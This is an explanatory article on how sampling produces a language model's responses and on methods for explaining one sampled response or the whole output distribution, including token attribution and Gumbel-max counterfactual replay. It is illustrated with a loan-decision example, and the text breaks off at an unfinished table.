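# Explaining a Language Model's Output Distribution or a Single Sampled Response

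## How one prompt yields many answers

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most deployed systems pick each next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. A question about why a model gave a certain answer may therefore be about the response it produced, the probabilities of all the responses it could have produced, or the rule that turned those probabilities into one response. Methods for explaining language models differ in which of these they address.

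Runs can differ in substance as well as wording. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports five runs of one prompt with Claude Opus 5.5, all on the same day. The model had to judge whether a device's documents met a requirement about testing glucose meters. In two runs, it cited the same document but relied on different studies within it and gave opposite labels. In the other three, it answered "Cannot determine".

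### From raw scores to a response

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, a model returns a probability for each possible next token (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

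The system then draws a random number and uses it to pick one token according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the network computes new scores for the longer text. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, once "all" has been added, "the" follows with probability 0.77. The cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. An early draw can therefore change the probabilities of every later token.

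The probability of a whole response is a product for the same reason. The system draws "all" 44% of the time, and in 77% of those cases "the" comes next, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the general rule is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so the product does not assume that tokens are independent. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion. Any exact wording of a long response is therefore improbable, even when its gist is nearly certain.

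Several settings change the probabilities before the draw. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the logits $z$ before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores, which makes the most probable token even more likely. In the four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at $T = 0.5$ and to 0.95 at $T = 0.1$. At $T = 10$ the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and is intended to involve no randomness.

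Top-p truncation removes the unlikely tokens altogether. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it as "nucleus sampling" in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They found that sampling from the full distribution gave incoherent text, which they attributed to the tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Their rule keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain. With $p = 0.9$, the toy example keeps "all", "the" and "your", which add up to 0.92. "That" is removed, and the probabilities of the other three rise to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

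These settings are part of the decoding policy, the rule that turns next-token probabilities into an answer. The policy also covers anything the system does with finished responses, such as self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Customers who build on a model do not always control the policy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that set the temperature or a truncation threshold can fail with an error.

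All the intended randomness comes from the random numbers used in sampling. *Heads or Tails* (2025) models the sampler as a function of the next-token probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1. Once those random numbers are fixed, the whole process is deterministic, so it makes sense to talk of replaying a response with the same numbers.

### From responses to answers

A trajectory is everything the model produces in one run, including its reasoning, any tool calls (requests to other software) and the final answer. The output distribution assigns a probability to each response the model could give to one prompt under stated settings. Nobody can write it out in full because, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary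 of 100,000 tokens, there are already 10<sup>100</sup> responses of twenty tokens. Researchers instead estimate the distribution by running the same prompt many times and counting the results.

Counting exact strings would be of little use, since "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", an example from Rauba and colleagues, are different strings with one meaning. The answer distribution groups responses that have the same final answer or decision. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gives the formula. If a parser $\varphi$ maps each response to an outcome, the probability of outcome $a$ is the sum over all the responses that map to it:

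$$\pi(a) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y) = a} P(y \mid x).$$

The researcher's choice of parser can decide the result. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, gave a small Gemini model the details of a borrower with an income of €60,000, yearly debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. Under the rules in the prompt, debt payments at 40% of income meant "Medium risk". They tried five versions of the prompt at three temperatures, with 100 runs of each, and some runs classed the borrower as "High risk". One version asked for the label first and an explanation on the next line. Some of its responses opened with "High risk" and then corrected this to "Medium risk" further down. A parser that takes the first label counts these responses as errors, while one that uses the whole response counts every run of that prompt as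 correct. If a bank's software read only the first line, it would treat the borrower as high risk in these cases despite the correction.

Raising the temperature can make the distribution over tokens much flatter without doing the same to the distribution over answers. In the same paper, when asked for the best music album ever, with no explanation, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 45 of 50 runs (90%) at temperature 0.8 and 41 of 50 (82%) at temperature 2.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only other answer at either setting was *Abbey Road*.

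### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose a bank uses a language model as a loan assistant. The assistant reads an application, writes out some reasoning, and either approves or refuses the loan. For one application, it refuses with probability 0.4 and approves with probability 0.6. If the bank removed one line of that application, the probability of refusal would fall to 0.2. The bank runs the assistant once on the full application, and the assistant refuses.

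The applicant's question, why the assistant refused this application, is about a single trajectory, and the law already gives some people a claim to an answer. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a company or public body makes on the basis of certain high-risk AI systems. A person significantly harmed by such a decision may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A July amendment moved the obligations for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. In the United States, under official commentary published by the CFPB, the consumer-finance regulator, a creditor must disclose the principal reasons for denying an application. A good answer for the applicant would identify facts in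 the application, or steps in the assistant's reasoning, that made the difference in this run. Telling the applicant that refusal was 40% likely would be accurate, but it would give no reason for the refusal and nothing to correct or contest.

A developer is more likely to ask why refusal is 40% likely, because they can't change the run that already happened and want to know what the assistant will do with the next thousand applications. The answer is which parts of the input change that probability and by how much. For example, removing the line lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2. This explanation doesn't need to refer to any particular trajectory.

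An auditor might also ask the bank why its system lets one draw decide. This question is about the decoding policy, so it has to be answered by the people who chose the settings, and even a complete account of the network's internals would not answer it. If the decision were a single token, greedy decoding would approve this applicant every time, because approval has the higher probability. If the model reasons before deciding, approval is no longer guaranteed, because greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, and the one path it follows can end in refusal even though most sampled paths end in approval. An adequate answer would state which policy the bank used, why it preferred that policy to the alternatives, and whether it knew how often identical applications would get different decisions.

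These roles can overlap. An auditor may ask the bank all three questions, and a refused applicant has good reason to ask about the single draw as well.

### Attribution and the trouble with single comparisons

Attribution assigns parts of the input, or steps of a trajectory, a share of responsibility for an output, usually by removing something and seeing what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, work this way. The methods differ in how they remove parts of the input, which model behaviour they try to explain, and how they summarize each part's influence.

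In the loan case, removing the line could mean deleting it or replacing it with something neutral. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead keep the position of a prompt token and average over all the tokens that could have stood there, weighted by how probable each one is given the rest of the prompt. Their score for the token is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with the original token and its probability under that average. The measured influence also depends on how the change is summarized. For the loan, the line's influence on refusal is 0.2 as a difference of probabilities and log(0.4/0.2), about 0.69, as a log ratio. If the probabilities had been 0.04 and 0.02, the log ratio would have been the same, but the difference would have been ten times smaller.

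Sampling causes the most difficulty in choosing which behaviour to explain. A classical credit-scoring model always returns the same score for the same application, so calculating the score once with a given line and once without it is enough to show that line's effect. Rauba and colleagues object to making the same comparison with a language model, because each decision is a single draw from a distribution and any difference between the two may be due to chance.

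The size of the problem is easy to work out. Suppose that nobody changes anything and the assistant simply runs twice on the full application. The two decisions differ if the first is a refusal and the second an approval, or the other way round:

$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48.$$

So a comparison with no change to the prompt shows an "effect" 48% of the time, which is also how often two applicants with identical files would get different decisions. Deleting the line halves the risk of refusal, but the decisions with and without it differ with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is less often than when nothing changes.

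Starting from the refusal helps only a little. A new run approves the application 80% of the time without the line and 60% of the time with it, so the 80% rate alone is not strong evidence that the line caused the refusal. Covert and colleagues trace removal-based explanation back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one and attributes their different outcomes to that difference. Two independent runs of a language model do not meet this condition, because the random draws change along with the line.

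In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers about how they judge variable outputs. One complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another. Another recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to find rare responses. More commonly, participants sampled five to ten outputs to get a sense of the distribution.

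Ten runs of each version of the application are too few for the loan assistant, because the standard error of the difference between the two refusal rates is 0.2, as large as the effect. With a hundred runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.06, which is small enough for the developer to detect the effect. But the applicant's refusal came from one run with its own random draws, and an average over two hundred new runs does not show whether the line changed the outcome of that run.

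## Explaining why the model gave this response

The refused applicant received one response and has to live with its consequences. That is a good reason to explain that response rather than the others the assistant might have written, which never reached anyone. Similarly, a developer whose model has put a false claim into a summary needs to know whether that claim came from the source document, and summaries the model didn't write are of little help.

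Explaining a single response is also more practical, because anyone who runs a model on their own machines can compute the response's exact probability by multiplying its token probabilities. The calculation involves no sampling, so it avoids the sampling error that made ten runs of each application too few. If a bank keeps the prompt, the response and the model, an outside expert can repeat the calculation later and should get the same number. Rounding can differ slightly between runs on graphics processors, and Shilpika and colleagues used deterministic settings to prevent this.

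Many researchers define attribution this way. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), for example, defines a token attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input and one sequence generated from that input, and returns a score for each part of the input.

### Scoring a fixed response

The procedure starts from a stored response. The researcher gives the model the original prompt followed by the response and, at each position, records the probability of the token that is actually there instead of drawing a new one. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the response's log-probability:

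$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The researcher then changes the prompt, for example by deleting a line, and repeats the calculation with the same response. If $x'$ is the changed prompt, the line's score is $F(x; y) - F(x'; y)$. A positive score means the response is more probable with the line than without it.

Suppose a response's three tokens have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 given the full application, and 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9 without the line. Removing the line lowers the probability of the response from 0.36 to 0.18, so the line's score is log(0.36/0.18), or 0.69. The whole score comes from the second token, because only its probability changed.

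A test of how the prompt affected a given text has to rescore that same text under the changed prompt. Having the model write a new response would answer a different question, as Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*.

Deleting parts of a prompt one at a time can miss repeated information. If two lines report the same missed payment, deleting either one alone may change nothing. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead masks all the tokens under study at once and divides the total change in the response's log-probability among them. It runs the model on the original and the masked prompt, each followed by the same response, and then works backwards through the network. At each operation it uses the ratio of the actual change in output to the actual change in input, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at a single point. The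 shares therefore add up to the total change, and a negative share marks a token that made the response less likely. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that deletes highly ranked tokens and rescores the stored response.

### Averaging over the tokens that could have been there

A prompt with a word missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The averaging score of Shilpika and colleagues avoids this problem. For a prompt $p$, a response $r$ and a token at position $\mu$, it is

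$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{-\mu})},$$

where $p_{-\mu}$ is the prompt with position $\mu$ left open. The numerator comes straight from the model. The denominator is a sum over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$P(r \mid p_{-\mu}) = \sum_v P(r \mid p_{\mu \to v})\, B(v).$$

The first factor is another fixed-response calculation, this time on the prompt with $v$ at position $\mu$. The second factor, $B(v)$, is the probability of $v$ at that position given the rest of the prompt, including the words that come after it. Language models of this kind predict only forwards, so they don't supply this number directly. Bayes' rule builds it from forward predictions:

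$$B(v) = \frac{P(v \mid p_{<\mu})\, P(p_{>\mu} \mid p_{<\mu}, v)}{\sum_u P(u \mid p_{<\mu})\, P(p_{>\mu} \mid p_{<\mu}, u)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of $v$ given the earlier words, multiplied by the probability of the later words given the earlier words and $v$. Dividing by the denominator makes the values of $B$ sum to 1.

For example, suppose an application contains the words "Missed payments: two", and the only other possibility is "none". After the earlier words, "none" has a probability of 0.8 and "two" has 0.2. The next line mentions a late fee, which has a probability of 0.01 after "none" and 0.04 after "two". Multiplying each word's probability by that of the late fee gives 0.008 in both cases, so $B$ is 0.5 for each word. If the stored response has a probability of 0.4 with "two" and 0.1 with "none", the average is 0.25, and "two" scores log(0.4/0.25), about 0.47. Swapping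 "two" for "none" would give log(0.4/0.1), about 1.39.

The average includes the original token, which lowers the score and limits how high it can go. The denominator is at least $B(p_\mu)\,P(r \mid p)$, so $A_\mu$ can't exceed $-\log B(p_\mu)$. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 95% certain, the token scores at most about 0.05, even if the response depends on it completely. A fact that an application states twice therefore tends to score low in both places, so averaging doesn't solve the problem of repeated information.

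Shilpika and colleagues applied the score to eight small open models, from GPT-2 (137 million parameters) to a version of Qwen3 (1.7 billion), using seven short prompts. One prompt states the year NASA launched the Cassini probe and then asks for it. Another asks what year Albert Einstein visited Mars. For each model and prompt, they scored one response from greedy decoding and one from top-p sampling. For top-p, they ran the prompt 500 times and scored the most frequent response.

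Words that structure the prompt, such as "Sentence" and "Question", received high scores. These scores depended partly on how each model splits words into tokens. GPT-Neo splits "Sentence" into two tokens, and the word scored lower in GPT-Neo than in models that keep it whole.

A negative score means that other tokens would, on average, have made the response more probable. In one case, a negative score led to a better prompt. Asked about Cassini, a small Llama model answered "1997" and then drifted into remarks about declarative sentences. The second half of "Passage" in the prompt had a negative score, and by the same calculation "entence" was a better fit. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" made the answer more coherent, and the nonsense word "Passentence" worked just as well.

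They also compared the scores with newly generated responses. For each position in the prompt, they took the most likely tokens, enough to cover 90% of the probability, and ran the model with each one in turn. Where the original token's score was far from zero, the responses varied more and the original response appeared less often. This is the paper's best evidence that a score computed from one response can predict what happens in other runs, but the test used seven prompts and models much smaller than the leading ones.

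The method requires a lot of computation because it sums over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 40-token prompt requires four million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most probable tokens but leave that for future work.

### From tokens to passages

Most readers have little use for a score on every token, and the input may be many pages long. Context attribution scores larger units, such as sentences or retrieved documents. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this called MExGen. It scores paragraphs or sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, which limits the number of model runs. The simplest version drops one unit at a time and measures the fall in the average log-probability of the stored response's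 tokens. Another version drops units in small combinations, fits a linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as scores.

When a company provides only a model's text and not its probabilities, MExGen has the model respond to the shortened input and measures how similar the new response is to the original. The response is then no longer fixed, and if the model samples its output, single comparisons are noisy again. Scoring by text similarity also changes the rankings. On news summaries by a small model called DistilBART, the rank correlation between log-probability scores and five kinds of text-based scores was only 0.43 to 0.58. The text-based scores agreed better with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95.

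To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output moved from the original. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, the parts MExGen ranked highest affected the output more than those ranked highest by PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for text. They also asked the models themselves which parts of the input mattered. On one set of news articles, Granite 3.3's own ranking scored 9.5, against 18.9 for MExGen with log-probabilities. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, with text-based scores and a different set of articles, the gap was small, at 13.5 against 14.1.

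In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, 57% said an explanation based on text similarity better showed how the model had produced a summary, while 35% chose one based on log-probability. The survey measured only how faithful the explanations looked to the practitioners. They may have chosen log-probability less often because it responds to details of wording that readers don't care about.

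### Attribution inside the network

Removing "Dallas" from the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" would show that the model's answer, Austin, depends on that word, but not whether the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step. To find such steps, researchers apply the same kind of scoring to parts of the network.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) score individual neurons, the single units in the network's layers. They choose an output quantity, such as the difference between two tokens' logits, and calculate how sensitive it is to each neuron's activation. To make the contributions add up, they treat the network's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers. A neuron's score is this sensitivity times the neuron's activation, or times the difference in its activation between two prompts. One backward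 pass through the network is enough to score every neuron.

They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" takes "are" and "The parent" takes "is". They kept about 200 of the highest-scoring neurons and set the others to their average activations, and the difference between the two verbs' logits stayed almost the same. For questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that represent steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the answer, which is stronger evidence that they matter to the answer than a high score alone.

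An explanation of this kind usually covers one token at one position, so someone has to choose which token of a refusal letter to treat as the decision. The explanation also depends on which output quantity is used. Nguyen applied another gradient-based method to the same tokens using the logit, the log-probability and the probability. The five highest-ranked prompt tokens for any two of these quantities overlapped by only 43% to 60% on average.

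Some methods that examine a model's internals don't explain the sampled response. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the description of neuron groups, and traces back from the sum of the five highest logits, regardless of which token is sampled. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the top score on a public benchmark for locating the parts of a network behind a behaviour, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But its method learns one ranking from a whole dataset, so it describes how a model does a task rather than how it produced one response.

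### The explanation depends on the draw

In the loan case, the line's score is log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 for an applicant who is refused and log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 for one who is approved. Two applicants with identical files could therefore receive different explanations. The refused applicant would learn that the line doubled the probability of refusal, and the approved applicant would learn that it cut the probability of approval by a quarter.

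A defender of the method can reply that the two applicants need different explanations because they received different decisions. This seems right if the explanation is for the applicant. But the developer wants to know how much the line influences the assistant, and that shouldn't depend on which response was sampled. Averaging the scores over many responses would remove the dependence, but the result would then describe the distribution.

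Comparing the response with a named alternative also helps. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines model failures by pairing the token the model produced with a plausible one that would have led to a more correct continuation. For a refusal, the natural alternative is approval. The line raises the odds of refusal from 0.2/0.8 to 0.4/0.6, so its score is 0.98, the natural logarithm of the ratio between these odds. The approved applicant's score is −0.98, so the line's measured strength is now the same for both applicants.

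### Wording and meaning

These loan scores use the total probability of refusal, but the basic method uses the probability of one exact text, so every word of that text affects the scores. Suppose the refusal opens with the applicant's name, which the model produces with probability 0.9 if the application contains it and 0.0001 if it doesn't. The name in the application then scores log(0.9/0.0001), or about 9.1, which is thirteen times the score of a line that doubles the chance of refusal. Averaging over the response's tokens, as MExGen does, shrinks both scores by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

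Exact wording can also hide an effect. Suppose the assistant has only two ways of refusing:

| Response | Probability with the line | Probability without it | Score of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal that cites missed payments | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 |
| Refusal that cites low income | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.59 |
| Any refusal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

An applicant who received the second letter would learn that the line made their response less likely, even though it doubled their chance of refusal. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in multiple-choice tests. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability between them, so a correct answer can rank too low.

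The usual tests of attribution don't catch this. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one test in which the tester removes the highest-ranked parts of the context and checks how far the likelihood of the original response falls. The applicant's name would easily pass this test, because removing it would make the original response much less likely.

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all responses that reach the same decision. In practice this means estimating the answer distribution by sampling, which gives up the method's main practical advantage.

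Another remedy is to score only the words that state the decision, but this works badly when the assistant reasons before deciding. If the stored reasoning includes the conclusion that the applicant can't afford the loan, "refused" might follow with probability 0.99 with the line and 0.98 without it. The line would score 0.01, because it influences the reasoning, which the calculation holds fixed. Nguyen describes a similar mistake, the "self-attribution fallacy", in which a reader sees that the model's own earlier words received most of the credit for the next one and concludes that the prompt didn't matter. Across short answers to 120 factual questions, those earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%.

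### Which response, and why it was drawn

Someone also has to choose which response to explain. Shilpika and colleagues took the most frequent of 500, which is a sensible way to compare models, but finding it requires 500 samples, so the choice already depends on the distribution. If the bank grouped the loan assistant's responses by decision and explained the most common one, it would explain an approval, and the refused applicant would still not know why they were refused. Long responses may have no most frequent text, because exact wordings rarely repeat.

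The formula can be applied to any stored response, including an unlikely one. But much of the testing has used typical responses, so there is less evidence about how well it explains unlikely ones. Nguyen's answers came from greedy decoding, and the selection procedure in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* assumes the token under study was the model's most probable one.

Even a perfect score would not fully answer the applicant's question. The facts in the application can explain why refusal had a probability of 0.4, but they can't fully explain why this run ended in refusal, since the same application usually leads to approval. The line would also score 0.69 whether or not this run would have ended in refusal without it, because the calculation doesn't use the random numbers that the sampler drew.

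## Replaying a response with the same random draws

If the same application could have led to either decision, there may be no explanation of why this run ended in refusal. Philosophers of science have argued over the same problem for chance events in physics, such as the decay of an atom. Peter Railton, in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), held that we explain a decay by deriving its probability from physical laws and adding that it happened. Such an explanation of the refusal would only derive its probability, 0.4, and add that it occurred. David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that we can explain a chance event by citing its causes. But he denied that anyone can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, since the same causes could have led to either.

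Christopher Hitchcock disagreed in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999). On his account, a factor can help explain why one outcome occurred rather than another if it changes the odds between them. The line in the application passes this test because it raises the odds of refusal, but it passes for every refused applicant, including any whom the assistant would have refused without it.

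Unlike an atom, a sampler is a program, and its random numbers usually come from a fixed calculation. A bank can therefore record them and reuse them to find out what the same draws would have produced without the line. This gives the line's fixed-noise effect, which is how removing it changes one run when the sampler reuses the original draws. The fresh-noise effect is the average change from removing the line when the sampler makes new draws. Papers usually call the fixed-noise effect "counterfactual" and the fresh-noise effect "interventional".

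### The Gumbel-max construction

Removing the line changes the next-token probabilities, so a replay needs a rule for using the old draws to choose tokens from the new probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) independently proposed the same rule, the Gumbel-max trick.

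At each position $t$, the sampler draws a separate random number $g_{t,v}$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. These numbers follow the Gumbel distribution. A program can produce one by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\log(-\log u)$, and about 90% of the results lie between −1.1 and 3.0. The sampler adds each number to its token's logit $z_v$ and takes the token with the largest total:

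$$y_t = \arg\max_v \,(z_v + g_{t,v}).$$

Each token is selected with exactly its softmax probability, so the output distribution is the same as in ordinary sampling. Log-probabilities can replace the logits, because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

Suppose for now that the loan decision is a single token. With the line, refusal wins if its random number exceeds approval's by more than log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The difference between two Gumbel draws exceeds $d$ with probability $1/(1+e^d)$, which here gives 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, as it should. Without the line, the difference has to exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the probability is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Two refused applicants with identical files might have these draws:

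| Draw for "refuse" | Draw for "approve" | Difference | Decision with the line | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Refused | Approved |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | Refused | Refused |

The assistant gave both applicants the same decision on the same facts, but the decision depended on the line for only one of them.

If the bank kept no record of the draws, the refusal shows only that the difference was above 0.41. Of the runs where it is, 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 have a difference above 1.39. So if the line were removed, a refused applicant would still be refused with probability 0.5 under reused noise, compared with 0.2 under fresh noise. The two figures are consistent because the first covers only refused applicants. Out of 100 runs on the full application, 40 end in refusal, and 20 of those would still do so without the line. The 60 approvals would all stay approvals, because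 their differences are below 0.41 and therefore below 1.39. The total without the line is 20 refusals in 100, the same as the fresh-noise rate.

Replaying also restores the condition that Mill's method of difference requires. Replaying an unchanged application always returns the original decision, whereas two independent runs disagree 48% of the time.

### Recording the draws or inferring them

Reusing the random seed, the number that starts the generator, can give the wrong draws when a researcher changes a word in the middle of a response. The researcher feeds the response up to that word back into the model and lets it continue, but the generator starts again from its first draws, which originally belonged to the opening words. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by saving the generator's internal state before each token, so they can recreate the noise when they need it. In the software library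 PyTorch, saving the state takes 16 integers per token, while saving the noise itself would take one number for every entry in the vocabulary.

Simulations in other fields have the same problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) argues that each event in a simulation must keep its own noise, even when a change adds or removes other events. In a language model, the noise belongs to a position in the response, and positions only roughly match events. If the altered response has one extra word near the beginning, each later word gets the draws that the next word had in the original.

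Most existing text comes without any record of its noise. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore work backwards from the text, one position at a time:

1. They draw a total for the token that appears in the text. With log-probabilities as the scores, this total follows the standard Gumbel distribution.
2. They draw totals for all the other tokens, each from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability and cut off at the winning total.
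3. They subtract each token's log-probability from its total, which leaves the noise.
4. They run the changed model or prompt with this noise. If the new text is longer than the original, they make fresh draws for the extra positions.

Many different noise values could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of alternative responses. If the noise behind a refusal was not recorded, the procedure would give the applicant a probability of 0.5 rather than a yes or no.

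### What happens when models replay text

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short fantasy story. In it, Captain Lyra finds an island said to grant a wish, reaches for its treasure and ends up with nothing. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh draws, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. When they reused the draws, the second sentence was identical, but the plot later changed, and Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words.

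In this run, the captain's name determined whether the ending was happy. That doesn't show that the model tends to write happier endings for captains called Maeve, because that would be a claim about the output distribution.

For a larger test, they took responses to 2,000 questions from a public set of chatbot conversations. They replaced one token in the first half of each response and, separately, one in the second half, then regenerated the text that followed. Reusing the original random draws produced text closer to the original response than fresh draws did, for both Llama and Ministral-8B-Instruct, with and without truncation.

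They also had the models invent census records, changed each person's sex, and replayed the rest of the record. In Llama's 114 records, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Comparing the medians in the original records would have missed this, because they were the same for both sexes. A researcher could also have found the average effect by regenerating each record many times with fresh draws, but the claims about individual records depend on the Gumbel-max rule.

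Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. They used MEMIT, a technique for editing facts in a model's weights, to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT2-XL and, in a separate edit, the koala's habitat to New Zealand. They also tested steering, which shifts a model's internal activations towards a trait such as honesty, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. For each change, the original model generated 500 completions, each from the first five words of a random Wikipedia sentence. They then inferred the noise behind these completions and replayed it through the changed model.

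The sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should have left them almost unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10–15% between the original and replayed text. Instruction tuning had more visible side effects. The original Llama 3 described Richard Joseph Grosh, an academic, as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, while the tuned version called him a politician and changed his birthday by four days.

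On sentences about the Louvre, the edit was incomplete and too broad. Of 75 sentences that originally placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. One of the sentences that switched to Rome also gave the museum a new founder and founding date. Because the noise was the same, fresh draws can't explain these changes. But edit distance is a poor measure of how much an edit altered the model's probabilities, since a small shift that changes one early token can change the rest of the sentence.

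### Later uses

Reusing noise can reduce the number of runs needed for a comparison. With shared noise, 40 pairs of runs estimate the line's average effect on the loan decision as precisely as 100 pairs of independent runs, because shared noise produces fewer differences unrelated to the line. Chatzi and colleagues have since used shared noise to compare different language models with fewer samples.

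*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) extended the method to a system that acts on the world. An operator describes the mobile network settings they want, Llama 3 8B-Instruct turns the request into a configuration, and the model then reports how the network performed. To work out what a different request would have led to, the researchers reuse the model's token noise. They have no record of the randomness in the network, such as fluctuating traffic, so they estimate it from the observed results and feed the estimate into a simplified simulator.

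In 100 test cases, the mean error in data speed was 0.15 with this method and 0.28 when they ran the new request through the full network with fresh noise. They got the correct answers by rerunning the network with its original seed. This was possible because the "real" network was itself a simulation, and an operator of a physical network could not check the answer this way.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses the noise to keep a rewritten text close to its source. The method infers noise under which a language model would have written a student's summary, then replays that noise while asking the model for a version with a different score. A multiplier controls how strongly the noise pulls the new text towards the old. With an untrained Llama model, replaying the noise raised similarity to the student's summary from 0.31 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, with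 little change in how well the rewrites matched their target scores. McNichols and colleagues don't treat the result as what the student would have written, because students plan and revise rather than draw one token after another.

### Why output frequencies can't settle a single case

The loan figure of 0.5 depends on the Gumbel-max rule, and no number of ordinary runs could confirm it. A fair coin shows why. Let $Y$ be an answer that is 0 or 1, let $X$ be 1 if a certain line is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and let $U$ be the result of a fair coin toss, also 0 or 1. Here are two possible samplers:

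- $Y = U$. The answer is the coin toss, and the line has no influence.
- $Y = U \text{ xor } X$. The answer is the coin toss if the line is absent, and the opposite of the coin toss if it is present.

Both samplers answer 1 with probability 1/2, with or without the line, so their output distributions are identical. But for the same toss, removing the line never changes the answer if $Y = U$ and always changes it if $Y = U \text{ xor } X$. We can't tell the samplers apart from ordinary runs, because each run shows the answer to only one version of the prompt, not the answer the same toss would have given to the other.

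The loan probabilities leave similar room. This table shows two ways in which 100 runs could behave:

| Decision with the line | Decision without it | Gumbel-max | Another mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
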